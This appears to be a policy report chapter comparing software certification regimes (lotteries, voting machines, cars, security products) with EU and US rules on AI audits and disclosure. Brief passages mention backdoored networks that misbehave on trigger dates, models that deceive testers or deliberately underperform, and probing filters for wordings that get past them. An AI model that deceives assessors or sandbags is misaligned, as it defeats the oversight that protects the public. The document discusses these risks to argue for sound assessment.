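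A lottery fraud in the United States shows why certifiers check so thoroughly. Eddie Tipton, information-security director of an association that ran lotteries for 33 states, added a few lines to the program that drew the winning numbers. According to Forgrave's *The man who cracked the lottery*, the program started from a number Tipton could predict when the draw was on one of three dates in the year and that date fell on a Wednesday or Saturday evening. This cut the possible results of a draw from nearly 11 million to a few hundred. These conditions were met less than once a year on average, and statistical tests run on any other day would have found nothing wrong.

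Investigators discovered the code in 2016, about ten years after the first rigged draw, on an old machine that Wisconsin had kept in storage. Tipton added his lines after a security firm had reviewed the program and found it legitimate, according to NBC Chicago's *Lottery Insider's Brother Arrested in Jackpot-Fixing Scandal*. A more careful review would therefore not have helped, but comparing signatures before each draw could have exposed the change. Someone could also train a neural network to misbehave on certain dates. It too would pass ordinary tests, but investigators would have no suspicious lines of code to find.

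### Voting machines

The US Election Assistance Commission certifies voting systems against its Voluntary Voting System Guidelines, currently version 2.0, from 2021. Federal certification is voluntary, but many states require it. The manufacturer hires an accredited laboratory and gives it all the source code the manufacturer wrote, but generally not the code of unmodified commercial components such as the operating system. The laboratory reviews the code, tests the system, produces a "trusted build" from the source and records signatures that election officials can check later. The commission publishes the test plans and reports, minus trade secrets, so the public learns more about voting systems than about most certified software.

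A laboratory can have a product's source code and still miss its faults. In 2007, California's secretary of state had University of California researchers examine voting systems from Diebold, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia that were already certified and in use. The researchers, who had the source code as the laboratories did, found serious weaknesses in all three systems. A virus could have spread from one Diebold machine to others. Laboratories at the time mostly checked whether code followed the prescribed programming conventions, while the university teams looked for ways to attack it.

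Version 2.0 of the guidelines reduces reliance on code review by requiring software independence, which means that an undetected fault in the software must not be able to cause an undetectable change in the election result. Most manufacturers meet this requirement with paper ballots that voters can check and officials can recount. The public can therefore verify the result even though it can't read the code. This works because people can establish the correct count without the machine. Much of what a language model is asked to do, such as giving advice or summarising a long file, can't be checked as easily.

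### Security products

The Common Criteria, an international standard last revised in 2022, cover products such as firewalls, operating systems and the chips in bank cards and passports. The developer writes a "security target", which specifies what the product protects and against which threats. A licensed laboratory evaluates the product against this document, and a national body reviews the work and issues the certificate. The security target and a certification report are normally public.

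Developers can aim for one of seven evaluation assurance levels (EALs). At EAL1, evaluators work mainly from the user guidance and their own tests, and by EAL3 they also study the design and the development process. From EAL4, the developer must make the implementation of the security functions available to evaluators, which means source code for software and can mean the circuit design for a chip. Evaluators at EAL4 and EAL5 compare a sample of the implementation with the design documents, and from EAL6 the developer must map all of it to the design.

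Buyers can see from a Common Criteria certificate roughly how deeply the evaluators looked. A higher level means that they examined more evidence for the claims in the security target. Those claims may be modest, so a product certified at a higher level is not necessarily more secure. Brundage and colleagues propose a comparable four-level scale for AI audits, in which the auditor relies less on the company's own statements at each higher level.

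Some thirty countries recognise one another's certificates, but since 2014 generally only up to EAL2 or for agreed types of product. Many widely accepted certificates are therefore issued without anyone reading the code. Each certificate applies to a particular version of a product, so a customer who installs a security patch may be running an uncertified version. Developers can have minor updates added to the certificate, but major ones require a new evaluation.

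### Cars

A carmaker needs type approval from a national authority, such as Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority, before it can sell a new model in the European Union. Technical services, often private companies like the TÜV firms, test sample vehicles and examine the documentation. Approval in one member state is valid in all the others.

Two United Nations regulations extended this system to software, and the EU has applied them to all new cars since July 2024. Regulation 155 requires the authority to audit how the manufacturer manages cybersecurity across the company, and Regulation 156 requires it to audit how the manufacturer prepares, tests, documents and delivers software updates. Each audit leads to a certificate that lasts up to three years, and the authority also checks that the manufacturer applied these processes to the model being approved. A manufacturer with a certified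 update process can send out many updates without seeking approval, but it must go back to the authority when an update would alter something the type approval covers, such as braking performance. The manufacturer makes the initial judgement on whether an update would do so.

Authorities do not normally read a car's code, but EU law gives them and their technical services access to any software and algorithms they consider necessary for their work. Legislators included this power in a 2018 regulation, after Volkswagen had sold diesel cars that detected emissions tests and ran cleaner during them.

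The United States has no type approval for vehicle safety. Manufacturers certify their own cars against federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration then buys and tests some cars already on sale, investigates suspected defects, and can order recalls. Its investigations and recalls are public, but a car with new driver-assistance software can therefore reach American roads before any outside assessor has examined it. Emissions are an exception, because the Environmental Protection Agency issues certificates before sale.

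### Which assessors see the code

| Product | Who assesses it | Does the assessor see the code? | What happens after a change | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical software (US) | FDA | Rarely | New submission if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | At most a summary of the decision |
| Aircraft software | Aviation authority and company engineers acting for it | A sample, and more on request | Developer analyses the effects and retests | Data sheet and safety directives |
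| Slot machines (Nevada) | Private laboratory, then the state | All of it | Laboratory recertifies and the state approves | Standards and a list of laboratories |
| Voting machines (US) | Accredited laboratory, then a federal commission | All that the manufacturer wrote | Laboratory reviews the change and retests if necessary | Test plans and reports, minus trade secrets |
| Security products | Licensed laboratory, then a national body | From EAL4 | Minor updates added, major ones re-evaluated | Security target and certification report |
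| Cars (EU) | Technical service, then a national authority | On request | Authority steps in if approved features change | Little beyond the approval itself |
| Cars (US) | Manufacturer | No outside assessor before sale | Manufacturer decides | Recalls, investigations and some test results |

Whether a certifier expects someone to cheat predicts these differences better than the danger to life does. A slot machine laboratory receives far more code than the FDA normally sees for a ventilator, even though a faulty slot machine kills nobody. Casinos, manufacturers and their employees could all profit from a few hidden lines of code, and so could anyone who wants to steal an election or copy a bank card. Regulators of aircraft and medical devices mostly worry about honest mistakes, which tend to leave traces in requirements and test records. Their methods are weaker against a company that wants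 to deceive them, as European legislators recognised when they gave authorities access to the software in cars. AI developers also have a commercial interest in good test results, so methods designed to catch cheating may be the better model for certifying their systems.

Size also limits what certifiers can check. Estimates often put a modern car's software at 100 million lines of code, about a thousand times as many as in the infusion pumps that the FDA studied. No laboratory could read all of it at a reasonable price, and frequent updates would soon make the reading obsolete. Car regulators responded to both problems by auditing the manufacturer's processes. Large AI models are also too big to read and change often, so auditing the developer is attractive, but such audits reveal less about what a particular version will do.

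The products also differ in how many of the relevant situations tests can cover. A simple slot machine with three 20-position reels has 8,000 possible outcomes. A laboratory can add up the prizes for all of them and calculate exactly whether the machine returns at least 75% of the money wagered, as Nevada requires. Nobody can list every situation a car will meet on the road, so its assessors choose a limited set of tests. A general-purpose language model accepts any text. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰ ten-word sequences, most of them nonsense, and an assessor has to choose a few thousand to try.

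## What AI laws require of outside assessors and of public disclosure

No law in the European Union or the United States requires general-purpose models to be certified before release. The EU will require certificates for some AI systems with a defined purpose, such as medical software, but most developers of other high-risk systems will assess their own systems. California and New York require public disclosure instead, and Illinois will add annual audits in 2028. The US federal government has so far relied on voluntary cooperation.

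### Why most high-risk systems in the EU need no certificate

The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and that product already needs a third-party assessment. Annex III of the Act also lists high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Developers of all these systems must manage risks, use suitable data, keep logs, provide for human oversight, and reach an appropriate level of accuracy and security.

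Article 43 of the EU AI Act determines who checks that developers have met the legal requirements. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, developers in seven of the eight Annex III areas use "internal control", which involves no notified body. They verify their own quality system, check their own technical documentation against the requirements, and confirm that they designed the system as documented. A program that ranks job applicants or scores people for loans can therefore go on sale without anyone outside the company examining it.

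Biometric systems, which include facial recognition in public places and programs that infer emotions, follow a different rule. A developer that applies harmonised standards in full may still assess itself. It must hire a notified body if the standards do not exist or if it applied only part of them, unless it can rely on the Commission's common specifications instead. Biometric developers therefore need an outside assessor while standards and specifications are missing, when the assessor has little more than the law's broad wording to assess them against, but can do without one once standards exist and they follow them. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place.

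Legislators limited third-party assessment of Annex III systems for an initial phase because, according to the Act's preamble, certifiers had experience mainly with product safety and these systems pose different kinds of risk. The Commission can extend the notified-body procedure to the other seven Annex III areas without a new law, but it must first consider how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified bodies.

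### What a notified body may examine

The full third-party procedure is in Annex VII of the Act. The European Commission's *Annex VII* page gives these steps:

1. The developer applies to one notified body of its choice and declares that it has not made the same application to another. It submits the technical documentation and describes its quality system.
2. The notified body assesses the quality system, which covers how the company designs, tests and monitors its AI.
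3. It examines the documentation for the particular system. Where its task requires this, it gets full access to the training, validation and test data, possibly through a remote connection.
4. It may ask for more evidence or further tests. If the developer's tests don't satisfy it, it must run adequate tests itself.
5. If all other reasonable means have proved insufficient, it may submit a reasoned request for access to the model itself, including the relevant parameters, which for a neural network means the weights.
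6. It issues a certificate or refuses with detailed reasons. A developer whose training data failed must retrain the system before applying again.
7. It audits the company periodically, may visit the premises where the developer designs and tests its systems, and may test certified systems again.

A notified body thus gets access to the data well before the weights. This order suits many of the questions that arose with the X-ray tool, but it is less suited to detecting hidden behaviour. If a model with a hidden fault passed every test, the assessor would have no grounds to claim that the tests were insufficient.

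The certificate lasts up to five years for regulated products and up to four for Annex III systems. The developer must tell the notified body about any change that could affect compliance. A substantial modification requires a new assessment unless the developer planned for it in the original file.

### What authorities and the public may see

Market surveillance authorities can also demand a high-risk system's documentation and data. Under Article 74, they can obtain its source code if they need it to assess conformity and if tests and audits based on the other material have proved insufficient. Annex VII expressly provides for notified bodies to access the trained model and its parameters, but Article 74 mentions only source code, a term that fits conventional software better than neural networks. A company could therefore argue that its model's weights are not source code.

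Article 78 requires the Commission, national authorities, notified bodies and anyone else involved to protect trade secrets, including source code. They may request only the data they strictly need, and they must secure it and delete it when they no longer need it.

The public sees much less than assessors do. Developers of most Annex III systems must register them in a public EU database and describe their intended purpose, inputs and basic operating logic. If a notified body was involved, the entry includes a copy of the certificate. Entries for police and migration systems go into a section closed to the public. The technical documentation and the assessor's working papers stay confidential everywhere.

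Two other groups receive information that the general public does not. Organisations that use a high-risk system get instructions stating its accuracy and known risks. A person refused a loan or a job partly on the basis of an Annex III system's output can ask the organisation that made the decision to explain the system's role in it. This right helps the person contest the decision but gives no access to the system.

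### What changed in July 2026

None of these certification duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the requirements for Annex III systems to December 2, 2027, and those for regulated products to August 2, 2028. Lawmakers said they did this because standards and national authorities were late. A type of system already on sale by the relevant date stays exempt until the developer significantly changes its design, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. An X-ray program launched in July 2028 could therefore remain on sale for years without an assessment under the AI Act, although it would still need one under medical-device law.

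MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) reports that the industry association wanted a single route through existing device law. It adds that industrial AI won an exemption after pressure from Germany, while medical devices did not. Lawmakers moved machinery, but not medical devices, to a part of the Act under which sector-specific rules will take over the AI requirements. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that the great majority of AI-enabled medical devices count as high-risk because they already need a notified body.

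A medical developer will still go through one assessment, under the Medical Device Regulation, but the notified body must add the AI Act's requirements to it. The 2024 text already gave the notified body Annex VII's rights to data, further tests and, as a last resort, the model. The Omnibus added the assessment and continuing surveillance of the AI quality system. Device law does not explicitly grant access to training data or weights, so notified bodies will be able to inspect AI in medical devices more deeply than other medical software. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product law offers equivalent protection, and it may then limit the overlapping AI requirements.

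The Omnibus reduced public disclosure in one respect. A developer may conclude that its system is not high-risk even though Annex III lists the system's use, for instance because the system performs only a narrow preparatory task. The developer must still register it, but the public entry no longer includes a summary of the developer's reasons. National authorities can ask for the full assessment, so lawmakers replaced public disclosure of those reasons with confidential access.

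### Too few notified bodies

Few organisations, if any, can yet issue certificates under the AI Act. DEKRA, a German testing company, announced in March in *Standards for Trustworthy and Compliant AI* (2026) that it was the first to obtain accreditation for biometric AI, but an EU state must also designate it as a notified body before it can certify anything under the Act. Team-NB, the association of medical-device notified bodies, expected that designation procedures might begin in early 2027. That would leave less than two years to designate the assessors and then have them examine the devices.

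As a temporary measure, EU lawmakers let notified bodies that already work under product law assess AI in regulated products, provided authorities have checked their independence and competence. These bodies, about fifty of which cover medical devices, must apply for designation under the AI Act by January 28, 2028. The EU also created codes that show which technologies a notified body is qualified to assess. One covers generative AI, including systems built on general-purpose models, and another covers emerging technologies such as AI agents. Lawmakers evidently expect notified bodies to certify narrow products built on language models, but not the models themselves.

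Suppose a start-up builds a diagnostic assistant on a large company's language model and applies for the certificate without having the model's weights or training data. The amended Act requires the start-up and the model's supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the start-up needs to comply, and suppliers can now be fined for failing to do so. But a company that supplies a complete AI system can avoid the duty to assist by clearly specifying that customers must not turn it into a high-risk one. Certifying medical products built on language models will therefore depend partly on whether the model's developer wants that business.

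The Commission's AI Office now supervises most AI systems built by the same company as the underlying model. If the law requires a third-party assessment before sale, the Office is responsible for it. This arrangement excludes regulated products, so it mainly applies to biometrics. A company that based an emotion-recognition service on its own language model would apply to the Commission, which must delegate the assessment to a notified body. The company would pay that body directly.

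### What the EU asks of general-purpose models

A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose, so the Act regulates AI systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025). The rules apply to any developer that places a model on the EU market, wherever the developer is established, according to Osborne Clarke's consolidated text of the amended Act, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

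All these developers must keep technical documentation, which the AI Office can request, and give information to companies that build on the model. They must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless they pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate the models, try to provoke dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Act lets developers do all the evaluation themselves.

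The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified, independent outside evaluators test models with systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. They may skip the outside testing if the model is similarly safe to one already assessed, or if they searched for suitable evaluators and found none. They send the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model. They publish summaries of these documents only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may remove sensitive commercial information.

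Signing the Code is voluntary. When it appeared, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined. A signatory can use the Code to show that it meets its legal duties, but the European Union states in the Omnibus that codes of practice do not confer a presumption of conformity. Codes are therefore weaker than harmonised standards, and an outside evaluator's report under the Code is not a certificate.

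The AI Office can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts. It may do this when the developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks. It can demand access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and the Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers became enforceable on August 2, 2026, when the evaluation unit had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). With so few people, the office can examine some models closely but is unlikely to examine every new version. Developers do not have to wait for an evaluation before releasing a model.

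The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to commission an independent audit every year and publish the report, with confidential parts removed. Regulators are to start from these audits when they assess AI built into these services.

### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of "frontier" models, which are trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and places its heaviest duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Those companies must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarizes their risk assessment. They may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but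 they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

SB 53 requires no audit, but a company's published framework must describe how it uses third parties to assess risks, and its transparency report must state how far outside evaluators were involved. A company could apparently comply by reporting that it involved none. The company must follow its framework, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi, 2026), describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own safeguards while enabling government bodies to verify their claims. It adds that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

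New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is similar. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, but it does not require an independent audit.

Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor Pritzker signed in July 2026. From the start of 2027, developers must publish frameworks and transparency reports, and from 2028 large ones must also have an annual independent audit. According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the law also sets requirements for access, record-keeping and publishing results. The coalition, which advised on the bill, compares the auditors to accounting firms and argues that auditors need access to a developer's internal systems to verify that it follows its safety protocols and the law.

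Such an audit resembles the inspection of a medical-device company more than the certification of a device. It can show whether a developer did what it promised during the year, including whether it ran the tests described in its framework. But a developer may release several models between audits, and the auditor doesn't have to approve any of them first.

States are also starting to regulate the auditors. The same article describes two bills that California lawmakers passed in 2026. SB 813 calls for a state agency to convene working groups on standards for independent verifiers, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering AI audits. Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study a licensing system, so lawmakers there could consider a bill in early 2027.

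Since 2023, a New York City law has required employers that screen candidates with automated tools to obtain an independent bias audit every year and post a summary online. The auditor compares how often the tool selects or favours people of different sexes and ethnic groups. This requires data on the tool's results but no access to its code or weights, so the developer doesn't have to reveal how the product works. The audit doesn't cover anything else, such as whether the tool picks good employees.

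### Federal proposals and promises

The United States has no equivalent federal statute. A federal order of June 2026 provides for testing of AI models before release, but participation is voluntary and the testing framework is unpublished. Outsiders therefore can't tell what a model would have to do to pass, or which dangers the tests leave out.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on July 23, 2026. It takes up part of a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The bill would require model cards (short public documents on a model's abilities and limits), risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that increase with the developer's size (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for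 advanced AI*). It has supporters from both parties but has not become law. Its sponsors want uniform national standards instead of differing state rules, so if it passes, it could supersede the Illinois audits before they begin.

In a September 2026 accord, the White House obtained four commitments, without deadlines, from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the government published in early December. By December 31, 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

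The companies are thus due to hire auditors a month before they must have the standards those auditors might apply, and they will write the standards themselves. As Stan points out, the pledges remain voluntary and there is no deadline for finishing an audit. The published deadlines also do not cover releasing an auditor's findings, and critics object that the accord does not specify how independent the auditor must be.

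The variety of these measures reflects how loosely lawmakers and companies use the word "audit". The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) treats auditing, evaluation and verification as related forms of third-party assessment, and cautions that tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know are still very difficult to design. The table shows what each measure requires.

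| Required by law | Measure | Status in December 2026 | What an outside assessor sees | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment and disclosure | Illinois SB 315 | Signed; disclosure from 2027, audits from 2028 | Access on terms set by the law | Framework, transparency reports and audit information |
| Assessment and disclosure | New York City bias audits | In force since 2023 | Data on the tool's results | Summary of the audit |
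| Assessment and disclosure | EU Digital Services Act, for very large platforms | In force | What the audit requires | Audit report without confidential parts |
| Mainly assessment | EU AI Act, medical AI that needs a notified body | From August 2, 2028 | Documentation and data; weights as a last resort | Little beyond what device law requires |
| Mainly assessment | EU AI Act, biometric systems where standards are missing or not fully applied | From December 2, 2027 | Same | Database entry and certificate, except for police and migration use |
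| Disclosure only | EU AI Act, other Annex III systems | From December 2, 2027 | No outside assessor before sale | Database entry for most systems |
| Disclosure only | EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force; enforceable since August 2, 2026 | AI Office may demand access; outside evaluators only under the voluntary Code | Summary of training content |
| Disclosure only | California SB 53 | In force | Whatever the developer chooses to show | Framework and transparency reports |
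| Disclosure only | New York RAISE Act | From January 1, 2027 | Whatever the developer chooses to show | Safety framework |
| Neither | Federal testing order of June 2026 | Voluntary | Unpublished | No published framework |
| Neither | White House accord | Voluntary; auditor due by December 31, 2026 | Not specified in the deadlines | No deadline for publishing findings |
| Neither yet | FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Bill; would require both | To be settled if enacted | Model cards and other disclosures if enacted |

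## The case for confidential assessment in place of public disclosure

Illinois lawmakers decided that large AI developers should both publish safety documents and admit auditors. Brundage and colleagues make the fullest case for the view that an auditor should be enough for the most sensitive material. They argue that transparency alone cannot give people well-founded trust in the most capable AI systems, because many of the important details are rightly secret and need an expert to interpret them. They say auditors should therefore examine the secret material and publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on, as they already do with company accounts. Some of the contributors work for organisations that test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have a stake in the growth of auditing.

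Legal scholars had made similar arguments about simpler software. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) challenged the belief, then dominant in the legal literature, that transparency would make automated decisions accountable, and argued that publishing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a decision process is fair. Söderlund sets conditions for qualified transparency, a related idea in which an expert body sees information kept from the public. That body must understand both the system's technology and the social choices built into it, withstand outside pressure, and have the power to impose sanctions.

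The case rests on five claims:

1. Publishing a model's weights or the details of its safeguards helps thieves and attackers.
2. Trade secrets help to fund development, because competitors cannot copy what they cannot see.
3. Lay readers cannot judge raw material such as code, weights and test logs.
4. An expert with confidential access learns more than the public could.
5. A published verdict passes on enough of that knowledge for others to rely on it.

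### What publication would give away

The danger is clearest for weights. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's filters and monitoring, and can train it further until it stops refusing dangerous requests. The developer can't recall the copies. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two leading AI companies have had research secrets stolen, and think there are likely many more cases. Details of safeguards are also sensitive, because someone who knows exactly what a filter blocks can search for wordings that get past it.

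Secrecy also protects the tests. If an assessor publishes its questions, developers may train their next model on them, deliberately or by accident, and a high score will then mean less. In biosecurity, publishing the questions and answers may itself be dangerous.

This reasoning does not apply to a model whose weights are already public, and Brundage and colleagues largely leave such models out of their proposal. The reasoning also does not justify withholding everything about a closed model. An attacker gains little from learning who can halt a release, how often the model gave wrong medical advice, or how many incidents the company recorded last year, so a company that wants to keep those facts secret needs another reason.

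Every assessor given confidential access is one more party that could leak the model's weights. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on the company's premises or on monitored devices, and that companies divide the most sensitive material among several auditors. These precautions may not convince developers. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act would have let notified bodies obtain source code, but the final text gives them access to a model's parameters instead. Söderlund suggests that lawmakers made this change because developers doubted that notified bodies could keep secrets.

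The claim about trade secrets is weaker. A competitor that could read a developer's training methods could skip much of the research, and investors might then fund less of it. But patents can also protect inventions, and Söderlund cites legal scholars who would prefer them. A patent requires the inventor to publish how the invention works in return for temporary protection. AI companies usually choose trade secrecy because its conditions are easier to meet, and it can last indefinitely. Meta and DeepSeek have published the weights of expensive models and gone on to develop new ones, so a business can survive a good deal of openness, although neither company published its full training data.

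The need to fund research also justifies keeping information secret only if competitors could use it. A company may lose customers if a poor safety result becomes public, but those customers had good reason to want to know.

### Who can read the material

Kroll and colleagues point out that non-experts cannot read source code and that even experts often struggle to predict from it what a program will do. Data & Society's *Transparency ≠ Accountability* gives the example of Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, a free program that hundreds of thousands of web servers relied on for security. The code was public, skilled programmers worked with it regularly, and everyone wanted it to be secure, yet no one reported the flaw for more than two years.

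Heartbleed shows that publishing code doesn't guarantee that anyone will find its flaws, but publication can still help, since outsiders at Google and the Finnish security company Codenomicon eventually found this one. Kemper and Kolkman (2019), in *Transparent to whom*, conclude that algorithms cannot be held accountable without a critical audience. This counts against publishing files that nobody competent will read, but also against withholding files that academics, journalists or rival engineers would read and explain to everyone else. Lay readers' ignorance is therefore a good reason to appoint an expert, but not to keep the files from other experts.

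Kroll and colleagues have a stronger objection to relying on publication. A person who understood a published rule perfectly still couldn't tell whether anyone had applied it to their case, and a system that keeps learning may have changed before they finish reading. The US State Department's diversity visa lottery, which selects applicants at random, illustrates the problem. Even if the department published its program, an official could run the draw repeatedly until a favoured applicant won, and nobody could tell from the code. Kroll and colleagues would redesign such a lottery with tools from cryptography, roughly as follows:

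1. Before the draw, the department publishes a commitment, a string of characters that fixes the program and its secret inputs without revealing them.
2. Outsiders help to generate the random numbers, so that no official controls them.
3. After the draw, the department publishes a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the committed program produced the result but reveals nothing else.

This supports the claim that accountability doesn't always require published code. But it offers only limited support for confidential assessors, because the public could check the proof without trusting any assessor. The proof also shows only that the department applied the same rule to everyone, not that the rule was a good one. A similar proof could show that an AI company was running the model it had promised, but not that the model was safe. Brundage and colleagues hope to use zero-knowledge proofs in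 AI audits, but say researchers must first make them efficient enough for practical use at scale.

### What an assessor can learn

Members of the public can normally test only the finished product, with its safeguards switched on. An assessor can ask for a version without them, to find out what the model could do if they failed. It can also read internal risk assessments, interview staff, and check whether the company left bad results out of its published account. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have tested models before release, when the public could not, and found safety problems that the developers then fixed.

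Brundage and colleagues expect the advantage of confidential assessment over public disclosure to grow for four reasons. Companies may use their most dangerous systems only internally or offer them only to selected customers. Companies may also publish less about safeguards as criminals and states misuse AI more. Systems will become more complex, so their answers will reveal less about how they produced them. More capable models may deceive their testers or deliberately perform badly, which could be hard to detect from answers alone.

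These are good reasons to expect an expert to find more with full access than without it. They don't show that one team will find more than thousands of outside researchers and millions of users, who try things the team never thought of. The comparison also assumes access that assessors rarely get. Brundage and colleagues report that at the end of 2025 most evaluators could only query the model, much as a customer can. Kroll and colleagues call such black-box testing the least powerful way to understand a system. If assessors see little more than customers do, most of the case for relying on them disappears.

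### A certificate alone or a published summary

In the strong form of the position, the public receives only a certificate. In the moderate form, it also receives a summary of what the assessor examined, how, and with what limits.

Brundage and colleagues hold the moderate form of this position. Kroll and colleagues would also keep many details secret, but they call it socially unacceptable to disclose nothing about the basis for a decision. The strong form is easier to find in practice than in scholarship. Aviation regulators come close to it by keeping the software file secret, and some AI companies lean towards it. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators may publish, because they worry that findings could reveal trade secrets. A company can reasonably ask to remove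 trade secrets from a summary, but if it also makes the final decision on what counts as a trade secret, it can remove anything it wants.

There are some reasons to publish only a certificate and keep the rest of the assessment confidential. A published list of what the assessor did not test could show attackers where to look. Most buyers would not read a summary anyway, just as few people who buy a kettle read the laboratory's report. But a certification mark on a kettle is useful because anyone can find out what the standard requires. General-purpose models have no equally settled standard, so buyers would learn very little from a certificate alone.

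Brundage and colleagues offer a sample conclusion for a light audit, in which auditors evaluated a model for three weeks through its programming interface and found no evidence that it could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. A reader learns how long the auditors looked, what access they had and which danger they looked for, and can see that a longer search might have found more. But a certificate based on the same work might state only that the model had passed. Financial auditors call this problem the "expectations gap", because the public believes that an audit rules out fraud, while auditors promise much less.

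Brundage and colleagues also cite polling that suggests Americans prefer evaluation by independent experts to self-assessment by companies, and even to direct testing by government. This is evidence that people would rely on an assessor's verdict, but whether they would be right to depends on whether the assessor reports what it finds even when the developer is paying.

The US government has been more secretive than even the strong form requires. In August 2026, the White House planned to share the details of its framework for evaluating advanced models only with participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Semafor reported concern in the industry that companies outside the briefings might not volunteer for reviews they knew so little about. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, called the plan a "behind-closed-doors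 de facto licensing regime". Officials had also told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models, according to a Wall Street Journal story described in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The administration later declined to produce key documents about the framework, despite an agreement with a non-profit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

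The case for confidential assessment assumes that the verdict will be published, so it does not support a scheme that publishes neither its criteria nor its findings. There may still be good reasons to keep individual test questions secret.

### The charge of secrecy

Critics can object that even the moderate form replaces trust in a company with trust in an assessor whose work nobody else can see. In response, Brundage and colleagues propose rules about what auditors must report and to whom. Every report would state its scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations, as well as what the auditor left out and why, including anything the company refused to show. The auditor should count a refusal without good reason against the company.

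The company's board, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full report. The company could publish a summary, but the auditor would have to attest that it was fair, and an arbitrator would settle disputes over what to remove. Another auditor with the full report and the same access should be able to repeat the key steps and reach similar conclusions. A supervisory body, modelled on the one that oversees auditors of US public companies, could inspect the auditors' work and withdraw their accreditation.

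These rules would make it harder for a company to suppress a bad finding. Arbitration is especially useful because an arbitrator can read the blacked-out text and judge whether the redaction protects a trade secret or hides a defect. The public would still have to trust the auditor, the arbitrator and the supervisor, but a false report would have to get past all three. For now, these rules are only a proposal. Companies and evaluators mostly negotiate their own confidential contracts, and the company can influence what the evaluator publishes.

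Brundage and colleagues call public disclosure the baseline on which auditing builds, and they don't want audits to replace it altogether. If a company has said only that it thought about safety before a release, an auditor who confirms this tells the public nothing useful. Laws that make companies publish specific commitments give auditors something to check. Auditors can then confirm that the published version is accurate and that the company redacted no more than it needed to. Under this proposal, companies would submit weights, filter settings and internal records for confidential assessment instead of publishing them, but would still have to publish their commitments and a fair summary of the auditor's findings.

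## The case that public disclosure has no substitute

People who rely on a certificate have to trust the body that issued it, but anyone can check public evidence, use it to contest a decision, or learn from it without asking permission. Advocates of disclosure argue that even an excellent assessor can't replace this, because the public can't see the mistakes of an assessor that works in secret. Many of them still want third-party assessment, but they object to certificates that take the place of public evidence.

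Berendt, Danos and colleagues (2025), in *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act*, take this view in a position paper for the Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre. They want independent audits of all high-risk AI systems, before release and at intervals afterwards. They also want a central register of the outcomes that authorities, affected people and, where appropriate, the public could consult. Their definition of a third party includes academics, journalists and affected communities as well as accredited assessors. (Two of the nine authors work for TÜV Informationstechnik, a testing company that would probably gain business from compulsory audits.)

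Advocates of disclosure also object to the standards behind the certificates. Large companies dominate the committees that write these standards, while civil-society groups can comment but not vote. A committee may have to decide how much more often a hiring program is allowed to err for one group of applicants than for another. If industry settles that question and the developer's file stays secret, the public has no say in the rule and no way to see whether the developer follows it.

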